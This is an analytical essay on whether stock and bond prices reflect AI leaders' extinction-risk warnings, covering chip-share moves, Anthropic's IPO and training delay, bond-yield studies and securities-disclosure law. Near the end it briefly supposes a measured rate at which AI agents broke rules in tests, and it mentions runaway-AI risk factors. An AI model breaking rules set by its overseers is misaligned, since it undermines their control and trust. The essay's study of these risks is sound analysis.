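Market watchers quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) said on the Sunday that any weakness in chip shares might be short-lived, because demand for computing power still exceeded supply. The weakness was short-lived. By early Wednesday chip shares were recovering further, according to the Austrian news agency APA's *US-Börsen eröffnen vor Zinsentscheid überwiegend erholt* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised rates that afternoon and shares fell. On Thursday the chip index gained 3.14% and the S&P 500 1.14%, according to 金融界's *美股收涨，半导体板块暴力反弹，英特尔市值一夜飙升超2700亿元* (2026).

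The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was at about 11,820 before Amodei's essay. It stood at 12,433 during trading on September 23, even after falling 2% that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026). It had therefore regained all its losses within six trading days and was about 5% above its level before the essay.

One explanation is that investors concluded there would be no real slowdown. Luria had doubted it from the start, since no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down at all. The other explanation is that good news about chips outweighed the essay. Intel's chief executive said that week that the company could supply only half of what its customers wanted, and its shares rose 7.7% on Thursday. Both explanations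 are probably partly right. In either case, investors judged the call to slow down by its likely effect on chip orders, which continued to come in.

### How investors received Anthropic's offering

Two months after Hubinger's warning, his employer, Anthropic, sold shares in its IPO at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It had expected a price between $70 and $78, and it also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, as Krudy reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026).

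The investors who stayed away gave familiar reasons, none of them related to extinction. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes", and mentioned doubts about the size of the market and Anthropic's ability to defend its position in it. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, said that investors can often buy a company's shares on better terms long after it goes public. The strong demand shows that a chief executive can give a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe and still raise a record sum. But nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without the warnings, so the warnings may still have affected the price.

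The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, reached $115 and closed just above $97, 17% above the $83 offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The next day they were around $86, according to Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). On November 24 they fell 6.5% to $81.91, closing below the offer price for the first time, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026).

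Anthropic's shares were down 13% at one point on November 24, and nobody could immediately say why, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). One analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", meaning that buyers and sellers were still working out what the company was worth, as Dina reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). Analysts at three other firms remained positive. The shares could presumably gain about as much in a morning, also for no clear reason.

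### November 30

Amodei announced the training delay on the morning of November 30, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed 15.86% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) rounds the gain to 15.9%. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, gained 1.45% that day. Even if Anthropic usually moved three times as much as the Nasdaq, its abnormal return would be more than 11%.

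But nobody knows how much Anthropic's shares usually move with the market. They had traded for only six days before November 30, which gives five daily changes in closing price, and a researcher would normally want about 120. One of the five was the 6.5% fall on November 24. Another was a gain of almost 11% on November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Compared with these moves, a rise of 16% is large but not extraordinary.

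Other news included rumors in the AI industry over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Investors expected it to announce what would be an extremely valuable technology. The research actually concerned an algorithm that would need a quantum computer to run and does not threaten systems now in use, according to 金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026). On the same Monday, Ives published a note predicting that Anthropic's shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, according to AiSeek's digest of news reports, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

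Many other technology stocks also rose that day. Alphabet gained 7.35% after the investment bank Jefferies praised its newest Gemini model, and the memory-chip maker Micron gained more than 6%. Two cybersecurity companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, rose 10% and 8%. A six-week delay at one AI lab is unlikely to explain the cybersecurity companies' gains, though the rumors about encryption could.

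The delay may not have been news. Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed that the company postponed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was almost certainly the same delay, since the purpose and length match. If so, anyone who had read the prospectus learned only that the delay would last at least six weeks, and the share price should have reflected the rest since the first day of trading.

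The timing of the day's gain is also odd. Investors could read Amodei's essay before trading began, so most of their reaction should have shown up in the opening price. More than half of the gain came later. Some investors may have needed time to think about a long essay, but part of the later rise probably had another cause.

Nobody could have confidently predicted the direction of the move either. A delay might hurt Anthropic by giving its rivals time to catch up, or help it by reducing the risk of an expensive accident or strict new rules. Commentators can use one of these effects to explain a move in either direction, so the rise is poor evidence for either effect.

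### Earlier cases

The clearest case of an executive's forecast moving share prices is about quantum computing, not catastrophe. On January 7, 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told analysts that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and that 20 years was a reasonable guess. The next day Rigetti Computing fell about 45%, IonQ about 39% and D-Wave Quantum about 36%, while the S&P 500 rose slightly. These companies' shares were always volatile and had risen enormously in the previous months, but it is hard to explain such large falls in several companies at once, in a calm market, by anything other than Huang's forecast.

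Huang's remark had such a large effect because the companies had very little revenue, so nearly all their value depended on when customers would start buying. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, delaying all of a company's profits by five years reduces its value by 38%, so an expected delay of about five years was enough to justify the fall. Huang also had no quantum computer company to promote, which may have made his forecast more credible. That March, he invited the companies' executives to explain at Nvidia's annual conference why he had been wrong.

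Altman's remark about a bubble is a much weaker case. In August 2025 he told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and The Verge published this on Friday, August 15. The Nasdaq hardly moved on Monday. On Tuesday it fell about 1.5%, Nvidia fell 3.5% and the data company Palantir fell about 9%. Many journalists blamed Altman, but if his words had alarmed investors, they should have started selling on Monday. By Tuesday people were also discussing a report from a group at MIT that 95% of organizations had seen no return on their generative AI projects. Others were nervous about a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve that Friday.

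The software sell-off of February 2026 began with a product release. On January 30 Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, including one that could review contracts and do other legal tasks. On February 3 the legal and business publisher Thomson Reuters fell about 16%, its competitor RELX about 14% and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, about 20%. The S&P 500 fell less than 1%. This reaction also came late, two trading days after the release, but the companies that fell furthest sold the kind of work the plug-ins could do, which makes coincidence less likely.

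Amodei had been forecasting heavy losses of white-collar jobs since May 2025, which would hurt many companies that sell software and information to office workers. But many investors sold their shares in those companies only when Anthropic, his company, released a tool that could do some of the workers' tasks. When AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, several software companies whose shares had fallen on fears of AI were among the biggest gainers.

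A cheaper product can also lower chipmakers' share prices. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and apparently took far fewer chips to train.

### What systematic studies have found

No published event study seems to cover AI lab leaders' forecasts as a group, whether about catastrophe, when advanced AI will arrive, or jobs. The closest research is about a product and a different kind of statement.

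Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang studied the release of ChatGPT in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023). They estimated how much of each US company's work generative AI could do, then compared the share returns of companies with high and low exposure. After the release, shares in the more exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points more per day, apparently because investors expected these companies to save money on labor. The study is much stronger evidence than any single case because it compares many companies facing the same event, though it covers only one release.

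In *How Elon Musk's Twitter activity moves cryptocurrency markets* (2023), Lennart Ante examined 47 occasions on which Musk had posted about cryptocurrencies. He found significant abnormal returns overall, with much clearer effects for Dogecoin than for Bitcoin. A famous executive's posts can therefore move a price. But Dogecoin has no profits, so its price depends almost entirely on how many people want to buy it, and attention from Musk changes that directly. Nvidia and Alphabet do have profits, so the finding may not apply to their shares.

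### Spending, rules or probability?

One possible explanation for these cases is that prices move when a statement implies a change in spending or in the rules companies must follow, but do not move in response to the probability of catastrophe itself. The table compares this explanation with what happened.

| Event | What it implied for companies | Price reaction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
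| Huang's quantum forecast, January 2025 | Revenue would come much later | Quantum companies fell 36–45% | Strong |
| DeepSeek's model, January 2025 | Labs might need fewer chips | Nvidia fell 17% | Fairly strong |
| Altman's bubble remark, August 2025 | Investors might provide less money | Nasdaq fell 1.5%, two trading days later | Weak |
| Anthropic's plug-ins, February 2026 | New competition | Some legal publishers and services fell 14–20% | Fairly strong |
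| Hubinger's extinction estimate, September 2026 | Nothing specific | None that analysts noticed | Weak |
| Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026 | Less spending on chips, and possibly new rules | Chip index fell 5.9%, then recovered | Moderate |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Very little | Anthropic rose 15.9% | Very weak |

The evidence best supports the part about spending. On September 14 investors sold shares in the companies that would lose orders and bought shares in some of those that would save money. The rise in chip shares on the day of the November delay doesn't contradict this. Anthropic had about $900 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing, so postponing one training run by six weeks would barely change what its suppliers earn.

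A more accurate explanation is that share prices respond to anything that changes how much money a particular company is likely to make, or when, not only to changes in spending and rules. Huang's forecast changed neither, and the plug-ins competed directly with other companies' products.

Nobody has isolated the effect of possible new AI rules on share prices. Amodei's September essay asked for government involvement, but investors couldn't separate that request from the slowdown, and by the end of Monday Trump had publicly rejected the idea of new guardrails for AI. In November, the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections made tougher restrictions more likely. AP listed that prospect among several worries affecting AI shares, along with high interest rates and doubts about profits. This suggests that investors care about rules, but it doesn't show how much.

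The claim that investors ignore the probability itself is the hardest to test. Share prices on the days of two earlier statements are consistent with it. On May 30, 2023, the day of the extinction statement, Nvidia's shares rose about 3% and the company was briefly worth more than $1 trillion for the first time. On September 17, 2025, when Amodei gave his 25% estimate in Washington, the Nasdaq fell only 0.3%. However, other news may have affected prices on both days. Nvidia had just published a very strong sales forecast before the 2023 statement, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates on the afternoon Amodei spoke.

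Even if a clean test found no reaction, there would be more than one possible explanation. Investors might not believe the stated probability. They might have believed it and priced it in years ago, since Amodei has been giving roughly the same range since 2023. Or they might believe it but see nothing useful to do, because shares in any company would be worthless after human extinction. Sarma's answer fits the last explanation slightly better, but most investors have probably never considered the question carefully enough to have a single reason.

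The two September warnings differed in more than content. Hubinger leads a research team, while Amodei runs the company, and the heads of three rivals agreed with him within hours. If Amodei had given a new extinction estimate of 50% that Saturday and the others had endorsed it, chip shares might well have fallen on Monday, if only because investors would have expected governments to act. A probability can affect prices through politics in this way, and the effect could build up over months without causing an abnormal return on any one day.

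For a better test, researchers would collect every dated statement by lab leaders since 2023. People who haven't seen the prices would classify each statement as a probability, an arrival date, or a claim with consequences for spending or rules. Researchers would then exclude days with central bank decisions or major company results and compare the average abnormal returns for each type of statement. Until 2026 they could have used only the shares of chipmakers and the labs' large backers. They can now add SpaceX, and by about May 2027 Anthropic will have the 120 days of trading history that the method normally requires.

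## What would prices look like if investors believed the numbers?

An event study can detect only how prices react to new information. If investors had accepted a 10% chance of extinction years ago, shares would not fall when another researcher repeated the figure, but they would be cheaper every day than if investors had not believed it. The level of prices might therefore reveal such a belief even if daily price changes don't.

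### From a probability to a share price

Suppose investors believe there is a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, the bottom of the range Hubinger gave in September. To see what this does to a price, first turn it into a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the risk is the same every year and s is the chance of surviving one year, then

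s¹⁰ = 0.90, so s ≈ 0.9895

The hazard rate is 1 − s, or about 1.05% a year.

Now take an asset whose income grows forever at a rate g. Investors who want a return of r will pay 1/(r − g) times its yearly income. If they want 6% and expect income to grow by 2%, they will pay 1/0.04, or 25 times. Extinction has the same effect as a higher required return, because a future payment is worth having only if someone is alive to spend it. The hazard rate therefore goes into the denominator:

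1 / (0.04 + 0.0105) ≈ 19.8

The price falls by about a fifth. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, including two from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Chance of extinction | Hazard rate per year | Price as a multiple of yearly income | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 25.0 | None |
| 0.38% by 2100 (median superforecaster) | 0.005% | 25.0 | 0.1% |
| 3% by 2100 (median AI specialist) | 0.04% | 24.8 | 1% |
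| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 19.8 | 21% |
| 25% within 75 years | 0.38% | 22.8 | 9% |
| 25% within 10 years | 2.8% | 14.6 | 41% |

Amodei's 25% estimate had no time horizon and covered more than extinction. Even if he had meant extinction alone, the effect on prices could range from 9% to 41%, depending on when he expected it.

The calculation also assumes that the danger never ends. If people faced a 10% risk over the next ten years and none afterward, the asset would be worth about 22.9 times its income, a fall of only 8%.

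Nobody can tell from share prices alone whether investors are applying this discount. Investors who expected income to grow by 1% a year instead of 2% would pay 20 times income, almost the same as investors who feared extinction. Reasonable people disagree about long-run growth by at least one percentage point.

### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates may be a better measure of what investors believe. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

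The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and it includes the chance that they won't be alive later. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, implies a rate of 31%.

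The rule also explains why they prefer bonds to shares as a gauge. Subtracting g from both sides gives r − g = ρ + g(1/σ − 1), the denominator in the share calculation. If σ is 1, growth cancels out because the higher discount rate offsets the larger profits. Faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to their income if σ is below 1, and more expensive if σ is above 1. Economists disagree about which case holds.

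Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average. They cite research on individuals for the link between expected lifespan and saving. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

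The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. Changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in real rates. The main comparisons also left out cases where expected growth had moved by more than half a point between surveys, so applying the result to a jump of 29 points extrapolates far beyond the data. In theory, faster growth also might not reduce saving if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors, or if AI keeps inventing things they badly want to buy. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases.

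In January 2023, when real rates on bonds maturing in 30 to 50 years were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin reached a similar conclusion in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which he said was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought this rate ruled out any strong confidence in 30% growth, but that 5% growth, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect.

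### How much could rates hide?

Interest rates are much less sensitive to a small chance of explosive growth than the 31% figure suggests. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume about 14 times as much as today. If σ is 1, an extra dollar would then be worth about a fourteenth as much to them as it is now, so a bond payout in that future would be worth nearly as little as one after extinction. Investors buy bonds mainly for what they pay if growth is ordinary or poor.

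A 10% chance of such growth, starting now, would therefore raise the ten-year real rate by only about one percentage point. Simply averaging the two possible growth rates would give a rise of nearly three points. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the rate by 1.05 points.

Amodei put the chance of a bad outcome at 25% and of a good one at 75%. If he had meant extinction by the first and 30% growth by the second, and investors had believed him, ten-year real rates would be around 30%. They are about 3%, so investors don't expect radical change with near certainty, but they could still give extinction a 10% chance.

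### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks bond yields around the release of new models to look for changes in investors' beliefs. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets by holding the bond until it matures. The first version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision extended the study to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. To judge whether yields moved unusually, Andrews and Farboodi compared these dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years.

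Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release, possibly because outside testers already had the models. After correcting for the number of bonds examined, the result was statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, but not in one of 30 days.

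Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed afterward. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and barely changed around the other 13. Dropping any single date made little difference, but dropping some combinations of two or three removed the statistical significance. One of the dates, March 14, 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

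Falling yields are the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts for good news about AI. To explain the fall in a simple version of the theory, each release would have to lower investors' expectations of growth by about 0.05 points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in that yearly chance adds up to 2.9 points. Investors would have to have started in late 2022 believing there was at least a 25% chance per decade of one of these outcomes, then given up nearly all of that belief while AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. This is very hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

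They also tested part of this explanation. After extinction, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one would be equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds of nine years or more, so a changing chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

In other theories, yields can fall on good news. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this model AI enriches people who own shares, while the incomes of the people who set the price of safe bonds may fall. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that AI could also lower rates by improving expectations for the government's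 finances. If either explanation is right, low rates are not evidence that investors doubt AI.

The closest thing to a replication weakens the result further. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around releases of closed models, as in the original study, but rose by about the same amount around releases of open ones. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference based on whether forecasters had moved their predicted date for AGI earlier, which conflicts with the finding Andrews and Farboodi rely on most.

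Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their study is reasonable evidence that bond investors react to new closed models, but it doesn't show whether those investors expect a boom, a disaster or something more ordinary.

### Why real yields rose in 2026

Real yields have risen over the longer run. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from 2.06% in July 2025 to 2.36% a year later, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026). By December 3, 2026, it was 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58% in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and reached about 3% in August, close to an 18-year high.

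The ten-year yield rose by 0.89 percentage points in less than 17 months, close to the 1.05 points that a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would add. If nothing else had changed, the rise would match a new belief among investors in about a 9% chance of extinction or extreme abundance by 2036.

But much else changed too. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that big technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow $1.9 trillion that year, and investors expected central banks to raise interest rates. Ten central banks planned to raise rates in December, according to MarketWatch's *Bond yields are flashing the warning that preceded the 2008 crash* (2026).

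Analysts disagree about which cause matters most. Robin Brooks blames government deficits. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) argues from US data on saving and investment. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) describes what he calls a natural experiment from one week in November, when AI shares fell sharply because investors feared tighter rules on data centers, yet long-term yields hardly moved. He reasons that if AI had been pushing yields up, they should have come down. This is useful evidence against AI as the main cause, but it covers only one week, and companies don't cancel borrowing plans that quickly.

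Others see rising yields as a sign of optimism. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Yasmin (2026) reports that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested bond investors might be anticipating productivity gains from AI. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, gives the simpler explanation that traders are growing more confident in ordinary growth. None of these analysts attributes the rise in yields to fear of extinction.

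### Beliefs that prices might miss

Even investors who took the warnings seriously might have little effect on prices. They can't hedge against extinction, because no contract could pay them afterward. This matters only if believers are a minority. If most savers believed in the danger, they would save less, and interest rates would rise without anyone placing a bet. A minority could bet on rising yields by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, but they would profit only if other investors came to share their fear before extinction occurred.

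Such a bet is also expensive to hold. The trader has to pay the lender the bonds' interest, and loses roughly 8% on a ten-year bond each time its yield falls by a percentage point. Few fund managers have clients who would wait a decade for the bet to pay off.

The same technology could also bring large profits before any disaster, and that prospect could hide the fear in share prices. Comparing shares with bonds helps a little because, as Halperin points out, a greater risk of extinction should push shares down and interest rates up. In August, US real yields were near an 18-year high while shares were at record highs, so rising fear of extinction can't have been the main force acting on both. But that fear could still have been rising, with hopes of higher profits outweighing its effect on share prices.

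Researchers can also partly separate out the effect of government borrowing, using evidence like Brooks's. But they can't tell from prices whether investors disbelieve the numbers, or believe them but mostly can't afford to bet on them, because prices would stay where they are in either case. An anonymous survey of investors would be more informative.

### What the record valuations imply

In November, Anthropic's offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At 25 times yearly profit, it would need to earn $60 billion a year to be worth that much. If the profits take five years to arrive and investors want a return of 10% a year, the company must be worth $2.4 trillion by then and earn about $97 billion a year, somewhat less than Apple earned in its 2025 financial year.

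So the buyers were counting on an extraordinarily successful company, but they could pay this price while doubting that a "country of geniuses" will arrive by 2028 or that economic growth will ever reach 30%. Others may have paid it for a small chance of something much larger. A 10% chance that the company will be worth $24 trillion in five years, and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing, would justify the same price.

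Technology companies' own spending is more direct evidence of belief in the optimistic forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from AI spending and industry forecasts that expectations of economic growth are high but very uncertain. These expectations are mostly those of the executives who chose to build data centers, not those of investors in general.

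We can't infer from the valuations what investors think about catastrophe, because buyers with different beliefs could pay the same price. Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion to a buyer who sees no risk of extinction and expects it to earn $60 billion a year, and also to one who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and expects it to earn $76 billion a year. At that level of risk, a buyer who plans to sell after two years faces only about a 2% chance of extinction before then, and Anthropic's shares have often moved by more than 2% in a day.

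## What may a company tell investors about such risks?

A chief executive who gives a probability of catastrophe on a podcast usually risks only embarrassment. False or misleading statements to investors carry more risk, because people who buy shares can sue over some of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can bring its own cases. A company's warnings to investors might therefore be better evidence of what its leaders believe than their interviews, although the law doesn't require companies to put a probability on each risk and lawyers have good reasons to leave one out.

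### Before the offering

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, which contains the prospectus. The SEC interprets "offering" broadly enough to include publicity that stirs up interest in the company. Lawyers call a violation "gun-jumping". The rule exists so that investors first learn about the offering from a document that includes its risks.

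There are exceptions. A company can announce its plans in a few neutral sentences, as Anthropic did in June 2026, when it disclosed that it had submitted a confidential draft but had not set a price or a number of shares. It can privately sound out large professional investors. It can also keep publishing the factual information it normally gives customers, but this exception doesn't cover forecasts if the company isn't yet public.

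SEC chairman Paul Atkins has called these rules a "spider web", and the SEC last reformed them significantly in 2005, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative*. Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the SEC was preparing recommendations to modernize the whole IPO process.

A confidential draft doesn't count as a filing, so the strictest limits on what Anthropic could say applied until it filed publicly on October 26. Amodei published his call for slower AI development during this period. A court would probably not treat the essay as an advertisement for Anthropic's shares, because it was about holding back the company's own products. But a lawyer could argue that it also made those products sound extraordinarily powerful.

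### Google's Playboy interview

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, gave an interview to *Playboy* in April 2004, just before the company filed to go public. The magazine published it that August, days before the shares were due to go on sale. Google then added the whole interview to its prospectus as an appendix. According to *Google to Playboy* (2004), a post on a blog for securities lawyers, the company also added a risk factor that corrected three of the founders' statements and acknowledged that the interview might have broken the rules on promotion.

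Google told investors that the article had presented statements about the company "in isolation", without many of the related risks, CBS News reported. If a court found a violation, Google might have to buy back the shares it had sold. Google promised to fight any such claim, and its $3 billion share auction went ahead, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Executives' forecasts can cause the same trouble. In 2011, while Groupon was preparing to sell shares, its chairman, Eric Lefkofsky, told a reporter that the company would be "wildly profitable." Groupon had to tell investors in its prospectus not to rely on the remark. In both cases, lawyers worried because the executives had made their companies sound attractive. An interview in which Amodei gave the odds of catastrophe could be treated the same way, but a court would first have to decide that it helped to sell the shares.

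### Liability for the prospectus

Section 11 of the 1933 act makes a company liable if its registration statement contains a false statement of an important fact, or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares, although these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers can recover losses only for a fall below the offer price, so they have little reason to sue unless the shares have dropped below it.

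In 1995, Congress gave companies that are already public some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts. A company is generally protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and explains what could make it wrong, or if the plaintiffs can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The warnings have to be specific. The law firm Katten describes a case in which the database company MongoDB won protection because it had named the particular factors that might reduce its customers' usage.

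This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), when investors know the company least and its executives have the most to gain from optimism. A court may still find that warnings in the prospectus made a forecast harmless, but the company can't count on that. A prediction that AI will match Nobel laureates by 2027 is therefore riskier in an IPO prospectus than in the same company's next annual report.

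### After listing

Public companies must file annual and quarterly reports, promptly disclose certain major events, and keep their risk factors current. Their executives can't give important unpublished information to favored investors before everyone else. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*).

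The general ban on securities fraud covers private companies as well as public ones, and it can apply to anything an executive tells the market. In August 2018 Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud because the financing was far from settled, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to resolve the case. A jury later cleared him in a separate investor suit, which suggests such claims can be hard to win even when they concern a statement of present fact.

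Amodei could therefore raise his estimate of the probability of catastrophe to 40% in a public interview, as long as he believed it. If he told only a few fund managers, the company would have to decide whether the new figure was important enough to publish.

### Probability and magnitude

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is legally "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, an article in the law journal WJLTA, applies this standard to AI companies. It lists material risks including losses, lawsuits over training data and dependence on a few chip suppliers, and suggests that the most consequential may be a failure in a widely used model that spreads to all the businesses built on it.

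In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court set a further test for uncertain events. Basic, an industrial company, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The court held that whether an event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A merger is so important to a small company that talks about one can be material even while the merger is still unlikely.

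Multiplying the two shows how the test works, though the court didn't tell judges to do so. Suppose a catastrophe would make Anthropic, a $1.5 trillion company, worthless. If Amodei is right that the chance is 25%, the expected loss is $375 billion, which is plainly material because any investor would want to know about it. If LeCun is right that the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is $150 million, which may be negligible.

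Strangely, under this test human extinction could also matter less to an investor's decision than a smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic but left other companies standing. A reasonable investor wants facts that help in choosing between investments, and extinction would make every investment worthless.

### Opinions

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued under Section 11.

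An opinion can still create liability in three situations. The first is when the speaker does not hold it. The second is when it contains a false statement of fact, as when an executive says, "I believe our product is the best because we have the only patent", but a rival also has one. The third is when the speaker leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, an investor who reads that a company believes it is obeying the law will probably assume that it has asked a lawyer, so the statement may mislead if it has not.

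### An estimate outside the prospectus

Suppose an executive puts the risk at 25% in an interview and the prospectus gives no figure. Under *Omnicare*, the 25% is an opinion, so it isn't false if the executive sincerely holds it. It would be false if private messages showed that the executive thought the risk was 60%, or thought the danger was imaginary. The executive might also be liable for implying that the number came from careful modeling when it was a guess.

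It is harder to say whether a prospectus can mention the danger but omit the chief executive's own estimate of its probability. Investors could argue that the omission makes the disclosure a half-truth. Katten warns that a risk disclosure can mislead if the company should have quantified the risk and didn't. Mark Malek, the investment officer who told Axios that he worried more about operational failures, also thought it "telling" that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. A plaintiff would quote him to show that investors noticed the number.

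The company would have two good replies. First, Amodei's estimate was already widely reported, and courts judge an omission against everything investors could easily have known. Second, a personal estimate of a vaguely defined event, with no deadline, is very different from a measurement. The investors would probably lose, though they would have a much better case if the company had left out a number it had measured, such as how often its agents broke rules in tests.

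If Anthropic had printed the 25% figure, the company would have adopted it in a document that its directors sign, without the legal protection for forecasts. Lawyers for unhappy shareholders could then have asked what the figure was based on. Its absence is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic disagrees with Amodei.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) gives the figure as 93 of 335. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

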